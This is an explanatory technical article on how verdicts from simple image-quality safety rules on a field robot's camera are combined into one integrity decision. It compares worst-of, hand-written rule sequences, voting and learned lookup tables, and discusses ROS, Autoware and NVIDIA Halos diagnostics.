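# Combining safety-rule verdicts into one integrity decision for perception systems

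## What has to be combined, and why one decision is needed

A perception system is the set of sensors and software that a machine uses to detect what is around it. On a self-driving tractor, it may consist of a stereo camera, a laser scanner and a program that finds people in the camera images. When the images are poor, the program can miss a person and still produce output that looks normal. Engineers therefore add a much simpler layer of software made up of safety rules, which are small explicit checks that each examine the sensor data itself for one kind of problem, such as blur or overexposure. Each rule gives a verdict of ok, warn or bad. The machine has to combine all the verdicts into one integrity decision, which states how far its perception output can be trusted at that moment.

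Engineers can combine the verdicts into one decision by hand, using either what they know of the hazards or whatever combination fits a set of labelled images. They can also have a learning algorithm choose the combination, or treat the verdicts as evidence in a probability calculation. Ingibergsson, Kraft and Schultz (2019) compared hand-written and learned combinations in *Increasing Safety by Combining Multiple Declarative Rules in Robotic Perception Systems*. They took the rules, image labels and scoring method from their earlier work on field robots, which work outdoors in farming, forestry and construction.

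Mud can cover the lens of a field robot's camera, water can blur the view, low sun can wash out part of the frame, and a fault can make the camera send the same frame repeatedly. Seven checks on such a camera produce seven verdicts per frame, but the drive controller can carry out only one command at a time: go on, slow down, or enter the safe state. The safe state is the fallback when a machine's perception cannot be trusted, and for a field robot it is normally a stop.

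Each rule could issue its own command. *Towards a DSL for Perception-Based Safety Systems* (Ingibergsson, Suvei and colleagues, 2016) sketches such a design for a small orchard robot. The robot caps its speed if fewer than 30% of the brightness levels in a camera image contain any pixels, and stops if fewer than 10% do. It also caps its speed if fewer than 32 of its laser scanner's beams work, and stops if fewer than 26 do. Conflicts between these commands are easy to settle because a stop can outrank a speed cap. But the design gives engineers no way to specify that two mild problems at once amount to a serious one. *Explicit Image Quality Detection Rules for Functional Safety in Computer Vision* (Ingibergsson, Kraft and Schultz, 2017) raises the possibility of counting several warnings together as an error, but leaves it to future work.

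Each of the seven rules has three possible verdicts, which gives 3^7 = 2,187 possible patterns, and any method of combining the verdicts has to assign a decision to every pattern. The 2017 paper used 406 labelled images, which can cover at most 406 patterns, less than a fifth of the total, so the labelled data alone cannot determine what the machine should do in the remaining cases.

A decision with only two values, go and stop, would be simpler but would waste much of what a machine can do. Johansson, Alissa and colleagues argue that each sensor in a road vehicle should determine its own current capability, and that the vehicle can then compensate for a weaker sensor by driving more slowly or keeping more distance. A robot with several sensors can also rely less on its camera and more on its laser scanner. Stopping at every doubt is not a solution, because a vehicle with its emergency brakes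 permanently on is useless, as Machin, Dufossé and colleagues (2014) point out in *Specifying Safety Monitors for Autonomous Systems Using Model-Checking*.

### The seven image rules

Three of the seven rules in the 2017 paper (FB, BN and BF in the table below) use a histogram, which counts how many of an image's pixels fall into each of a series of brightness ranges, or bins. The pixels of a well-exposed picture of a field spread over many bins, whereas those of a picture taken through a covered lens fall mostly into a few dark ones. The blur rule uses a high-pass filter, which keeps rapid changes in brightness from one pixel to the next, such as those at the sharp outline of a leaf, and removes the rest. The rule for a frozen picture uses optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of the scene has moved between frames.

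| Rule | What it computes | Example hazard |
|---|---|---|
| FB (filled bins) | Share of histogram bins that hold more than 100 pixels | Wrong exposure |
| BN (bin distribution) | Fullest bin minus emptiest bin, divided by all pixels; only bins with more than 100 pixels count | Covered lens |
| BF (largest bin) | Fullest bin divided by all pixels | Wrong exposure |
| FR (high-frequency energy) | Energy of the image after a high-pass filter, divided by its energy before | Blur |
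| CA bottom (largest dark area) | Area of the largest connected region with brightness below 10 | Underexposed or covered region |
| CA top (largest bright area) | Area of the largest connected region with brightness above 245 | Overexposed region, for instance from the sun |
| OF (optical flow) | Share of image areas whose movement exceeds 0.2 | Frozen image |

Ingibergsson and colleagues describe these rules as simple independent operations, meaning that the software evaluates each one without reference to the other six. The verdicts are still statistically related, as the formulas show. BN equals BF minus the emptiest counted bin's share of all pixels. If 20 bins hold enough pixels to count, that share is at most one twentieth, so BN and BF rise and fall almost together. FB, BF and both CA rules all check for exposure problems, while blur and a frozen image each have only one rule aimed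 at them.

Engineers write the rules in the Vision Safety Language (ViSaL), a small programming language made for this purpose. Each rule states a condition that the data must meet, and a generator turns it into the code that runs on the robot. The idea goes back to *Towards Declarative Safety Rules for Perception Specification Architectures* (Ingibergsson, Schultz and Kraft, 2016), in which one line of code requires more than 10% of the histogram bins to contain pixels. The rules are short so that an outside reviewer, whose approval functional-safety standards call for, can read them and see what they are for. For the orchard robot, Ingibergsson, Suvei and colleagues estimated that a language of this sort would replace 8,454 lines of ordinary code with 14. This overstates the saving, because the 14 lines call pedestrian and object detectors that need code of their own. ViSaL returns a verdict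 for each rule, but the version that the 2019 study used had no syntax for combining the verdicts.

No way of combining verdicts can detect a fault that every rule has missed. In the first experiments in 2016, the robot's software checked the histogram and looked for a known landmark, a white square with a black cross. The landmark had to yield more than 900 points in the three-dimensional reconstruction of the scene. A fully covered lens triggered an error, but when the lens was only partly covered, both checks passed and the software wrongly accepted the images. The later rules for bin distribution and dark areas address this kind of case, but seven rules is still a short list. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that nine computer-vision experts spent a year cataloguing what can go wrong in a vision system and listed more than 900 entries.

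### From a number to a verdict

Each rule produces a number, and two thresholds turn the number into a verdict. BF is the simplest case:

BF = (pixels in the fullest bin) / (pixels in the whole image)

Ingibergsson and colleagues arrived at thresholds of 51.06% and 10.76% for one of their tests, which uses the share of pixels in the fullest bin. The verdict is bad if the share is above the higher threshold, ok if it is below the lower one, and warn if it is in between. Some of the images measured 752 by 480 pixels, and for those the thresholds are about 184,300 and 38,800 pixels.

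The researchers fitted these two numbers to hand-labelled images. They moved both thresholds in steps between the lowest and highest values that the rule took on the images, and kept the pair whose verdicts agreed best with the labels. The labels were for sharpness, although the hazard listed for BF is exposure. The same rule would probably get other thresholds if it were fitted to another label. The thresholds also depend on the number of bins. The fullest of n bins always holds at least 1/n of the pixels, so with the ten bins of the orchard-robot sketch, BF could never fall below 0.1, and hardly any image would pass as ok.

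The rules also differ in direction and unit. A large BF suggests a fault, whereas for FR and OF a small value does. The CA rules return an area in pixels, not a share of the image, so a dark patch that fills a tenth of the frame scores 3.6 times higher at the larger resolution in the dataset (1280 by 1024) than at the smaller. Converting the values to ok, warn and bad removes these differences, which makes it possible to write a readable condition over several rules. It also loses information, since a BF of 0.11 and a BF of 0.50 both become warn.

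### Where the warn region comes from

The middle verdict comes from research on safety monitors, separate devices that watch a robot and intervene before it does harm. In *Safety Trigger Conditions for Critical Autonomous Systems*, Mekki-Mokhtar, Blanquart and colleagues (2012) start from a risk analysis, look for the transitions that lead to catastrophic states, and place a safety margin on each transition where one can exist. Their example is a robotic rollator, a walking frame on wheels. Their earlier *Définition de règles de sécurité-innocuité vérifiables en ligne pour des systèmes autonomes* (2011) explains that the margin should let the monitor recognise a dangerous situation while there is still time to bring the system back to safety. It adds that the size of the margin is a compromise between safety and availability, which the robot's designers and the safety specialists have to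 settle together.

Machin and colleagues, who continued this work, give an example with speed. Suppose harm becomes inevitable above 3 m/s, so every state above that speed is catastrophic. The monitor applies the emergency brake as soon as the speed exceeds 2 m/s, so the states between 2 and 3 m/s are warning states and those below are safe. By definition, every path from a safe state to a catastrophic one passes through a warning state. Some quantities allow no such margin. If the monitor can observe only whether a robot arm is extended, there is no value in between at which it could step in.

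The 2017 paper applied the idea of the warning state as a margin to image quality, where it fits imperfectly. The idea works for speed because speed is continuous, and the model by Machin and colleagues assumes that a variable can only stay in its interval or move to a neighbouring one. But image quality can skip an interval. A clod of wet earth can cover a clear lens between two frames, and the rule then goes from ok to bad without passing through warn. The model also assumes that the monitor's own sensors are perfect, an assumption that image rules exist to check.

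In an image rule, the warn region therefore has a somewhat different purpose, which is to cover values where engineers cannot confidently say which side of a threshold the image belongs on. Ingibergsson and colleagues (2019) give this uncertainty as the reason for having several classes. A dust film that builds up over an afternoon may well pass through the warn region and give the robot time to react, but it would be unwise to count on that for sudden faults.

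### Labels for usable images

To check whether a verdict is right, someone has to judge how good the image was. For the 2017 paper, people looked at 406 images chosen at random from a database that an agricultural company had recorded with a front-facing stereo camera on a farm machine. They judged each image for exposure, movement, sharpness and how much of the view was covered, then gave it an overall usability label from 1 to 5. The general split of five-step labels into the three regions is shown below.

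| Usability label | Meaning | Images | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not usable | 36 | bad |
| 2 | Bad | 30 | bad |
| 3 | Average | 57 | warn |
| 4 | Good | 114 | warn |
| 5 | Perfect | 169 | ok |

The usability label matters most for an integrity decision because it describes the whole image rather than a single defect. It is also the most subjective label. A person can count moving areas or estimate what percentage of a lens is covered, but choosing between "average" and "good" is a matter of taste, and two people might well choose differently.

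Ingibergsson and colleagues allowed for this with what they call soft boundaries, meaning that they did not count a one-step mistake next to a boundary as an error. In their example, the label for covered images runs from 1 (everything covered) to 10 (nothing covered), where 1 to 3 is bad, 4 to 7 is warn and 8 to 10 is ok. If an image labelled 3 gets the verdict warn, it would be an error under strict scoring but is a correct acceptance under soft scoring. If an image labelled 4 gets the verdict bad, it is a correct rejection under soft scoring. The same rule applies at the boundary between warn and ok.

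This is reasonable where the labels are fuzzy and a label-3 image is not very different from a label-4 image. But the tolerance is the same in both directions, even though rejecting a slightly dirty image wastes only a little working time, while accepting one that is just too dirty may mean missing a person. Soft boundaries also need a scale with enough steps. The exposure label has only three (under, okay and over), so with a tolerance of one step on either side of the boundaries, no mistake is counted, and every rule the researchers tested for underexposure got a perfect score. They recognised this as an artefact, set the exposure results aside and concluded that a label needs at least four steps.

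### Precision, recall and F1

Three measures quantify how well the verdicts match the labels. All three depend on what counts as a positive, which in these papers is an accepted image. In fault detection, a positive is usually a detected fault, so readers used to that convention have to swap positives and negatives here.

An accepted image that is in fact unusable is a false positive. In safety terms it is a missed fault. A rejected image that was in fact usable is a false negative, or a false alarm. With these terms:

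precision = accepted usable images / all accepted images

recall = accepted usable images / all usable images

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If precision is low, the machine accepts unusable images, and if recall is low, it discards images it could have used. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is high only if both are high.

With three verdicts, acceptance is a matter of degree. Under strict scoring, a warn verdict is correct for an image in the warn region, a false positive for a bad image and a false negative for an ok one. Slowing a robot down for a perfect image is a smaller loss than stopping it, but the scores do not reflect this difference.

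When most images are usable, a safety layer can have high precision, recall and F1 and still accept many unusable images. If labels 3 to 5 count as usable, there are 340 usable images and 66 unusable ones. A layer that accepted 330 of the usable images and 20 of the unusable ones would have a precision of 330/350, or 0.943, a recall of 0.971 and an F1 of 0.957, even though it had accepted about 30% of the unusable images. A layer that accepted every image would still have a precision of 340/406, or 0.837, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.912. Ingibergsson and colleagues report these same values as the best usability scores for FB, BN and FR, which suggests that these three rules rejected no images at the chosen thresholds. The researchers also warn that the dataset is small and skewed towards good images.

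F1 also gives precision and recall equal weight. It is the F-beta score with beta set to 1, and a lower beta gives precision more weight. Since a positive here is an accepted image, a safety engineer would have reason to choose a beta below 1. The 2017 paper uses a beta of 1, although it states that classifying a bad image as good could be catastrophic.

### A blurred frame

On a cool morning, moisture forms an even film on an orchard robot's camera lens. The light is good, so the pixels spread over many histogram bins and no single bin dominates. The frame has no large black or white patch, and the scene shifts in the image as the robot moves. But the film blurs fine detail, and a pedestrian twenty metres away appears as a pale smudge. FR returns bad, while FB, BN, BF, CA bottom, CA top and OF all return ok.

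A simple majority vote would accept this frame by six to one. The worst-of rule, under which the decision equals the worst single verdict, would reject it. The majority is clearly wrong here, because none of the other six rules tests for blur. Their verdicts correctly indicate that the exposure is fine, the lens has no large opaque patch and the picture is not frozen, but none of this is evidence that the frame is sharp.

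This does not mean that FR should always prevail. FR did worse on the sharpness labels than Ingibergsson and colleagues had expected, and they suspected that either the filter or the labels were at fault. FR also measures fine detail, which a sharp picture can lack, for instance when the robot faces a smooth wall or bare, even soil. The sharp picture of the wall may therefore produce the same seven verdicts as the fogged picture of the pedestrian. A combination that uses only the verdicts from a single frame would then have to treat the two pictures alike. It could accept both and miss a fault, reject both and raise a false alarm, or slow the robot down for both.

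## Combinations written from the hazards

The fogged pedestrian and the smooth wall can produce the same seven verdicts, so someone has to decide whether the robot stops for both. In the top-down approach, engineers decide from what they know of the hazards. They start with a hazard, such as the robot hitting a person whom the camera did not show clearly, and turn it into a safety goal, in this case that the robot must not drive on images in which a person could be invisible. Then they write compound rules that serve the goal. A compound rule states what the decision is when several verdicts together meet a condition, for example "if the image is slightly blurred and part of it is black, the decision is bad".

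The main argument for this approach is that engineers can pair each compound rule with a safety goal. A reviewer who wonders why the robot stops when a slight blur and a dark patch occur together can look up the hazard behind the rule and judge whether the rule is strict enough, without knowing how the software measures blur. If the same rule had been fitted to labelled images, its only justification would be that it agreed well with the labels.

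Engineers can also write top-down rules before they have any data. A manufacturer needs some fallback on the first day a prototype drives, when it may have no labelled images, and dangerous combinations stay rare even later. The 2017 dataset had only 36 images labelled "not usable", so it can contain few examples of two serious faults at once, and possibly none of a camera that keeps repeating a frame taken through a muddy lens. A fitting method cannot learn how to respond to a case that is missing from its data, but an engineer who has thought of the case can write a one-line rule for it.

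*Rule-based Dynamic Safety Monitoring for Mobile Robots* (2016) makes a similar case for robot software as a whole. It proposes that engineers declare safety-critical concerns separately from the main program, as rules about externally observable properties, and give each rule a corrective action for when the software violates it. In experiments, such rules enforced safe behaviour in existing robot software. This is evidence that the mechanism works, but writing the right rules still depends on the engineers' hazard analysis.

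### The worst-of rule and the rule sequence

The simplest top-down combination is the worst-of rule. If the verdicts run in order from ok through warn to bad, the decision is

decision = max(FB, BN, BF, FR, CA bottom, CA top, OF)

The worst-of rule requires no data and no knowledge of how the hazards interact. Another scheme can catch more faults than worst-of only by returning a verdict harsher than the worst one it receives.

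Engineers sometimes have good reasons to be harsher than the worst-of decision. If all seven rules return warn, that decision is still only warn, so the robot only slows down even though the picture may be useless. Engineers may also want to be more lenient, for instance when they know that one rule often raises false alarms. A rule sequence, which is an ordered list of compound rules, allows both. The first compound rule that holds determines the decision, and a default applies to frames that meet none of the conditions.

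*Increasing Safety by Combining Multiple Declarative Rules in Robotic Perception Systems* lists four compound rules in a top-down sequence, followed by the default. The reasons in the right-hand column below are plausible, but they are not the researchers' own.

| Condition | Decision | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| Four rules warn | bad | Many mild faults at once |
| FR and either CA rule warn | bad | Blur, plus a region too dark or too bright to show anything |
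| Both CA rules warn | bad | Low sun next to deep shadow, with little usable view left |
| Both CA rules, BF and one further rule are ok | ok | Exposure is good enough to carry on |

This sequence is stricter than worst-of for mild faults. A frame with a slight blur and a medium-sized dark patch gets two warn verdicts. Worst-of would combine them into warn, but the sequence combines them into bad.

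The sequence is more lenient than worst-of for the blurred frame from the orchard robot, where FR is bad and the other six rules are ok. No rule returns warn, so none of the three rejecting conditions holds. Both CA rules, BF and FB are ok, which satisfies the accepting condition. The decision is therefore ok, and the robot keeps driving towards a pedestrian it may not be able to detect.

The accepting condition fixes three verdicts and requires only one of the other four (FB, BN, FR and OF) to be ok. It therefore accepts 3^4 − 2^4 = 65 patterns of verdicts, 50 of which contain at least one bad verdict. In the extreme case, the decision is ok even though BN, FR and OF are all bad. That pattern should be rare, because BF would have to be ok, and BN and BF rise and fall almost together. But FR and OF can easily be bad at the same time, for example when the lens is fogged and the camera repeats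 its last frame.

This result comes from reading the four rules as printed. It does not depend on their order, because the blurred frame meets only the accepting condition. It also does not depend on whether "warn" is meant to include bad, since a single alarm from FR meets none of the rejecting conditions either way. The result would change if the program the researchers ran also had an earlier rule that rejected any frame with a bad verdict.

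The meaning of "warn" affects how many of the 2,187 possible verdict patterns the default decides. If it means warn or worse, the default decides 198. If it means exactly warn, the default decides 1,439, about two thirds. These include the pattern in which all seven rules return bad, which meets none of the four conditions. Under this narrow meaning, a worse verdict could also lead to a more favorable decision, depending on the default.

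Writing a scheme by hand therefore does not make it conservative. Each of the four lines looks sensible to a reviewer who compares it with a hazard. The problem is what the accepting line leaves out, and a reviewer finds it only by checking which frames the scheme accepts.

The accepting line lets good exposure outweigh a blur alarm, which an engineer might reasonably want because FR had performed poorly on the sharpness labels. But the engineer should record that distrust as a decision about FR, with a reason, and it would not explain why the line also accepts a frozen picture. One way to repair the line is to add "and no rule is bad" to its condition. It would then accept 15 patterns instead of 65, and the other 50 would fall to the default, which would have to be strict.

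### The price of stopping at one alarm

A simpler repair is to add a line at the top of the list that returns bad if any rule is bad. This restores worst-of for bad verdicts, along with its false alarms.

Suppose each rule returns bad on a share *a* of usable frames, and the false alarms of different rules are independent. A usable frame gets through only if all *n* rules stay silent, which has probability (1 − a)^n. The share of usable frames that worst-of rejects is

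1 − (1 − a)^n

If seven rules each raise a false alarm on 2% of frames, independently of one another, at least one of them will do so on 1 − 0.98^7, or 13.2%, of frames. A camera that takes ten frames per second would then produce more than one false alarm per second on average, and a robot that stopped for each of them could hardly work. With twenty rules, the share would be 33.2%. To bring it down to 2% with seven rules, the engineers would have to get each rule's false-alarm rate below about 0.29%.

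The real figure is probably lower than 13.2%, because rules such as BN and BF are likely to raise false alarms on the same frames. But it can't be lower than 2%, the false-alarm rate of a single rule, even if the false alarms overlap completely.

The combined false-alarm rate can be higher for warn verdicts, which image rules can return quite often. If each of seven rules independently returned warn on 10% of perfect images, worst-of would slow the robot down on 52.2% of them. Every new rule closes a gap in the list of hazards but also reduces working time, so engineers under pressure to keep the machine running have a reason to leave rules out or loosen their thresholds.

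### Voting among the rules

The usual way to reduce these false alarms is M-out-of-N voting, in which the machine rejects a frame only if at least M of its N rules return bad. Worst-of is the special case in which M is 1. With independent false alarms, the share of usable frames rejected is

P(at least M alarms) = sum over k from M to n of C(n, k) × a^k × (1 − a)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k rules out of n. With the same seven rules at 2% each, requiring two alarms instead of one cuts the rejected share from 13.2% to 0.79%.

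Voting is well established where several sensors measure the same thing, but the seven image rules measure different things. A chemical plant, for example, can put three pressure sensors on one vessel and shut down when any two read too high. A single broken sensor then neither stops the plant nor prevents a necessary shutdown.

The table below shows how much this matters. In this example, a rule returns bad 90% of the time when the fault it tests for is present, and 2% of the time otherwise. One rule tests for blur and four test for exposure (FB, BF and the two CA rules). All the rates are invented, and all alarms are assumed to be independent.

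| Alarms needed | Usable frames rejected | Blurred frames accepted | Badly exposed frames accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 7 | 13.2% | 8.9% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 7 | 0.79% | 89.7% | 0.35% |
| 3 of 7 | 0.03% | 99.5% | 4.9% |
| 4 of 7 | 0.0005% | 99.99% | 32.7% |

For exposure, requiring two alarms eliminates almost all false alarms, and the machine still catches nearly all the faults. The same requirement works very badly for blur, because FR can reject a frame only when another rule happens to raise a false alarm at the same moment.

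Engineers can get much of the benefit without this damage by voting only among rules that test for the same hazard. Suppose the machine rejects a frame when at least two of the four exposure rules raise an alarm, or when any one of BN, FR and OF does. With the same rates, it would reject 6.1% of usable frames, less than half the worst-of figure. It would accept 9.6% of blurred frames, only slightly more than under worst-of, and 0.35% of badly exposed ones. The 0.35% figure is optimistic, because rules that use the same histogram will tend to miss the same faults. This method also requires knowing which rules belong together, which a hazard analysis can establish.

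The printed top-down sequence also contains implicit votes. "Four rules warn" is a 4-out-of-7 vote. The two conditions on FR and the CA rules together form a 2-out-of-3 vote, since any two warnings among the three make the decision bad. Counting warn verdicts in this way makes the safety layer stricter than worst-of, because several mild faults together count as a serious one, whereas requiring several bad verdicts makes it more lenient, because a serious fault then needs confirmation.

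Engineers can also take the vote over time, for example by rejecting the camera's output when FR has been bad in three of the last five frames. This removes brief false alarms without relying on other rules that cannot detect the fault. However, it delays the rejection. At ten frames per second, the third bad verdict comes at least 0.2 seconds after the first, and a robot moving at 2 m/s travels 40 centimetres in that time. Voting over time also does not help with the smooth wall, which looks just as smooth in every frame.

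### ROS: the highest level in the group

The Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used open-source collection of software for building robots, merges health reports by hand-written rules of this kind. Its diagnostic aggregator gathers status reports from drivers and other programs and sorts them into groups. Each report has the level OK, Warning or Error, and becomes Stale if no update arrives within a timeout, which is 5 seconds by default.

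According to ROS's *Using the GenericAnalyzer*, a group's level is the highest level among its items, which is the worst-of rule. If some but not all items are Stale, the group becomes Error, and if all are Stale, it becomes Stale. A program that reacts only to Error would therefore miss a fully silent group.

The timeout applies only to items that have reported at least once. If a laser scanner's driver crashes before its first report, the scanner does not appear at all, even as stale. Engineers can prevent this by specifying the exact number of items a group must contain, or by listing expected items by name, so that any absent from the list count as stale and missing. Another option discards stale items and is meant for programs that the robot loads and unloads while it runs. ROS's *Changelog for package diagnostic_aggregator* records a fix for a bug that made this option also remove stale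 items that engineers had marked as expected.

ROS 2, the current generation, keeps the same principle. According to ROS's *The diagnostic_aggregator package*, the output level is usually the highest input level, although whoever writes a group's analysis code can choose another rule. Reports that match no group go into one called "Other". Engineers can have everything in it treated as an error, but this is off by default. The aggregator publishes its results once per second. If engineers turn on the "critical" setting, it publishes any deterioration at once.

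These defaults suit the tool's main purpose of helping people see which part of a robot is causing trouble, but they are slow for an integrity decision. A robot moving at 2 m/s covers 10 metres in the 5 seconds before a camera check that has stopped reporting becomes Stale.

### Autoware: a separate decision for each way of driving

Autoware, an open-source software stack for self-driving vehicles, arranges its health reports in a graph. Autoware's *diagnostic_graph_aggregator* describes this graph as a set of fault trees, one for each mode of operation, such as autonomous driving, remote control, pulling over or an emergency stop. A fault tree shows which component failures make the whole system fail.

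The graph combines levels in two main ways. An "and" unit takes the highest error level among its inputs, as Autoware's *And* specifies. An "or" unit takes the lowest, according to Autoware's *Or*, so it reports an error only if all its inputs do. This N-out-of-N vote on errors suits components that can replace each other. Both units treat a stale input as an error.

In the example configuration in Autoware's *Tree tool*, autonomous driving needs both pose estimation, which tells the vehicle where it is, and obstacle detection. Pose estimation depends on the lidar (laser scanner) on the roof. Obstacle detection is an "or" of the front lidar and the front radar. Different failures therefore have quite different consequences:

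- If the front lidar fails and the front radar is ok, obstacle detection is ok and autonomous driving remains available.
- If both front sensors fail, the vehicle loses autonomous driving, pulling over and the comfortable stop, all of which need obstacle detection.
- If the roof lidar fails, it loses autonomous driving and pulling over but can still make a comfortable stop.
- Stop and emergency stop depend on nothing and are always ok.

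This is more useful than one verdict on the whole vehicle, because it identifies the fallbacks still available. But a hazard analysis has to justify the "or" unit. Radar can stand in for lidar only if it detects the obstacles that matter, and the graph includes no check of that assumption.

An "or" unit with no inputs is an error, but an "and" unit with no inputs is ok. This is mathematically consistent, since adding a first input to an empty "and" unit can only leave its level unchanged or make it worse. In a safety layer, however, if an engineer forgets to list the inputs to an "and" unit, the function always passes its check.

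Autoware can also latch an error, keeping it in force after its cause has gone. This prevents a vehicle from resuming as soon as a persistent fault briefly returns to ok. Autoware's *Diagnostics* gives an example in which an input is in error for 0.5 seconds and later for 1.5 seconds. With a latch time of 1 second, the shorter error clears by itself, while the longer one latches and remains until someone resets it. With a latch time of 2 seconds, neither error latches.

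### NVIDIA Halos: discarding what cannot be trusted

NVIDIA's Halos Outside-In Safety Blueprint is software for warehouses in which fixed cameras watch people and forklifts. *Deploy the Safety Core*, part of its 2026 documentation, describes two separate checks on perception. The Safety AI Monitor scores every frame against a quality baseline learned for that camera and reports the sensor as valid or invalid. The Perception Container Monitor checks whether the perception software is running properly and producing sound data, then issues one valid-or-invalid verdict for the whole chain of programs that turns video into detections.

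Detections reach the program that controls the forklift as entries with two flags, one for the health of the sensors and one for trust in the pipeline. Neither flag directly commands a stop. NVIDIA's *Integration Guide* instructs developers to discard any entry for which either flag is false, so one bad camera removes evidence without stopping the machine. If all sensors have failed, the example programs enter a safe state and stay in it until every fault has cleared and an operator then releases it.

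NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for version 1.3 classify the Perception Container Monitor, which produces the pipeline-wide verdict, as a preview and state that developers must not use it to trigger a safe state. While the verdict is invalid, the example programs log incoming events but do not act on them.

Discarding untrusted evidence is safe only if the machine's behaviour without new evidence is also safe, so it is risky when the last decision was permissive. One example program mutes a forklift's safety function while the forklift is inside a trailer and no person is there, and unmutes it when a person enters. If the pipeline becomes invalid during the mute, the program would log a person's entry without acting on it, and the safety function would stay muted.

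To detect missing reports, the Halos software uses heartbeats, short messages that each connected program sends every 5 seconds to show that it is still running. By default, according to NVIDIA's *SEI Configuration*, the software declares a program dead and raises a software-failure event after 50 missed heartbeats, or about 250 seconds. NVIDIA recommends a limit of 3 to 5, or roughly 15 to 25 seconds, for systems with steady timing, but warns that low limits are more sensitive to brief overloads. NVIDIA's *Safety AI Monitor (SAIM)* specifies a much stricter rule for start-up, under which every camera counts as invalid until it has delivered a sustained run of healthy frames.

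## Combinations chosen by hand from the data

The accepting line in the top-down sequence looks reasonable but lets a blurred image through. With labelled images, an engineer could have checked it by listing every image that the line accepts and counting those with usability labels 1 or 2. Being able to check rules this way is the main argument for the bottom-up approach, in which engineers choose compound rules because they fit labelled data. Engineers can misjudge which verdicts matter together. They may expect low sun next to deep shadow to ruin an image when most such images are usable, or overlook a pair of mild warnings that nearly always comes with an unusable image.

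### Searching for compound rules

*Increasing Safety by Combining Multiple Declarative Rules in Robotic Perception Systems* outlines a procedure in which engineers start from the worst-of rule. A program scores each possible combination of verdicts against the labels. The engineers add the best combinations as compound rules and can run the program again on the longer sequence.

The loop takes little computation for a few hundred images. Suppose a condition can either require a particular verdict from a safety rule or ignore that rule. Each of the seven rules then has four options (ok, warn, bad or ignored), which gives 4^7 − 1 = 16,383 conditions that use at least one verdict. With three possible decisions for each condition, the program has 49,149 candidate lines to score. If the engineers allow at most two verdicts per condition to keep the lines readable, only 630 candidates remain.

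In an invented example of one round, FR and CA bottom both return warn and no rule returns bad in nine training images. Worst-of therefore gives warn for all nine, but people have labelled seven of them unusable. The line "if FR and CA bottom both warn, the decision is bad" corrects seven decisions and makes two wrong, a net gain of five. If no other candidate gains more, this line goes into the sequence. The top-down sequence contains nearly the same line, so here the data would support what the engineers had already concluded from the hazards.

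A search over thousands of candidates also turns up lines that fit by accident. Of the 406 farm images that Ingibergsson and colleagues labelled, 66 were unusable. If a condition has nothing to do with usability and picks out three images, the chance that all three are unusable is

(66 × 65 × 64) / (406 × 405 × 404) = 0.41%

Among 1,000 such conditions, about four would appear to detect unusable images perfectly, but on new images each would be correct about one time in six.

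Accepting lines are much more prone to this problem because most of the images are usable. Three random images have a 59% chance of all being usable, so more than half of these irrelevant conditions would match only usable images and seem to justify accepting a frame. If a line accepts *n* independent images and all are usable, the engineer can be 95% confident that the true share of unusable frames among those it accepts is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For 20 images, that limit is 13.9%. To get it below 1%, the line would have to accept 299 images, all usable.

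Engineers also need to hold some images back for testing. If they hold back half of a 406-image set, they have 203 left for choosing rules, fewer than the 299 this one line would need. Even 299 is too low, because the formula assumes that the engineer picked the line before looking at the images, while a search picks it because it fits them.

### A decision for every pattern

The researchers also tried a more direct method. They looked at the verdict patterns in the data and based the compound rules on those. The extreme version of this method is a lookup table with one decision per pattern. *The Behavior-Knowledge Space Method for Combination of Multiple Classifiers* (Huang and Suen, 1993) proposed such a table for combining classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into classes. The software library pusion, which is for combining classifiers, includes a version of it. For image rules,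 the simplest table gives each pattern the most common label among the training images that produce it.

The table makes errors on the training images only where images with identical verdicts have different labels, like the fogged pedestrian and the smooth wall. Any other combination of the same verdicts must make at least as many errors there, so the table is a useful benchmark. If it makes many errors on the training images, the engineers need better safety rules or finer verdicts, because no other combination of the current verdicts can do better on those images.

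A new image may produce a pattern of verdicts that no training image produced. The 203 training images can cover at most 203 of the 2,187 possible patterns, or 9.3%, so at least 1,984 patterns have no training image. The real number must be higher, since many good images will share the pattern in which all seven rules return ok.

Many of the missing patterns, such as those in which BN and BF contradict each other, will hardly ever occur. The number of missing patterns therefore matters less than how often the robot will meet one. The standard Good–Turing estimate of this rate is roughly the share of training images whose pattern appears only once. If 30 of the 203 images each had a pattern that no other image shared, about 15% of new frames would show a pattern missing from the table, which is more than one every second at ten frames per second.

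Patterns that appear only once in the training data can cause errors even though they are in the table. Suppose the robot was standing still when its camera took one of the training images. Nothing in the picture moved, so OF returned bad, while the other six rules returned ok. The picture was sharp and got the label 5. If no other training image shows this pattern, the table will always accept it, even when the camera has frozen on a sharp picture while the robot is driving. This is overfitting, in which a model reproduces accidents of its training data that do not hold for new data. The score on the training images does not reveal the problem, because the table gives the right verdict for the one image with this pattern.

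Adding a few more images per pattern reduces the problem only slowly. If 70% of all frames with a certain pattern are unusable, a table built on one such frame has a 30% chance of accepting the pattern. With five frames and a majority decision, the chance is still 16%. Roli (2003), in *The Behavior Knowledge Space Fusion Method*, likewise concludes that lookup tables can perform very well with large and representative data, but otherwise are likely to overfit, and their errors on new data rise quickly. The paper suggests using linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum with a threshold, for the ambiguous patterns.

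Patterns with no images need a default decision. In the 2019 study, a frame that meets none of the compound rules gets the worst-of decision. This default settles two doubts about the top-down sequence. A frame with seven bad verdicts is now bad, and it no longer matters whether "warn" in the conditions means exactly warn or also includes bad, because both readings give the same decision for all 2,187 patterns. The accepting line is still a problem because it applies before the default.

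Worst-of is also a sensible default for a bottom-up sequence. The decision then differs from worst-of only where someone has seen images that justify the change, and all other combinations keep worst-of's caution and its false alarms. If the default were ok, the robot would accept a rare combination of faults because nobody had photographed it.

### Rules read off a learned tree

In the study's third handwritten scheme, which the researchers call inferred learning, an algorithm first learns a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in a decision. It then prunes the tree by cutting branches that do not hold up on other data. The engineers study the pruned tree to see which safety rules it tests and in what combinations, then write their own compound rules by hand.

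Suppose the tree tests FR first, then tests CA top on the images where FR returned warn, and ends in "unusable" when CA top also returned warn. An engineer can write this branch as the rule "if FR and CA top both warn, the decision is bad" and note the hazard as low sun on a fogged lens. Another branch may accept images although OF is bad. The engineer sees that the robot was standing still in all of those images and leaves the branch out. The engineer can thus find combinations they might not have thought of and remove those that hold only by accident.

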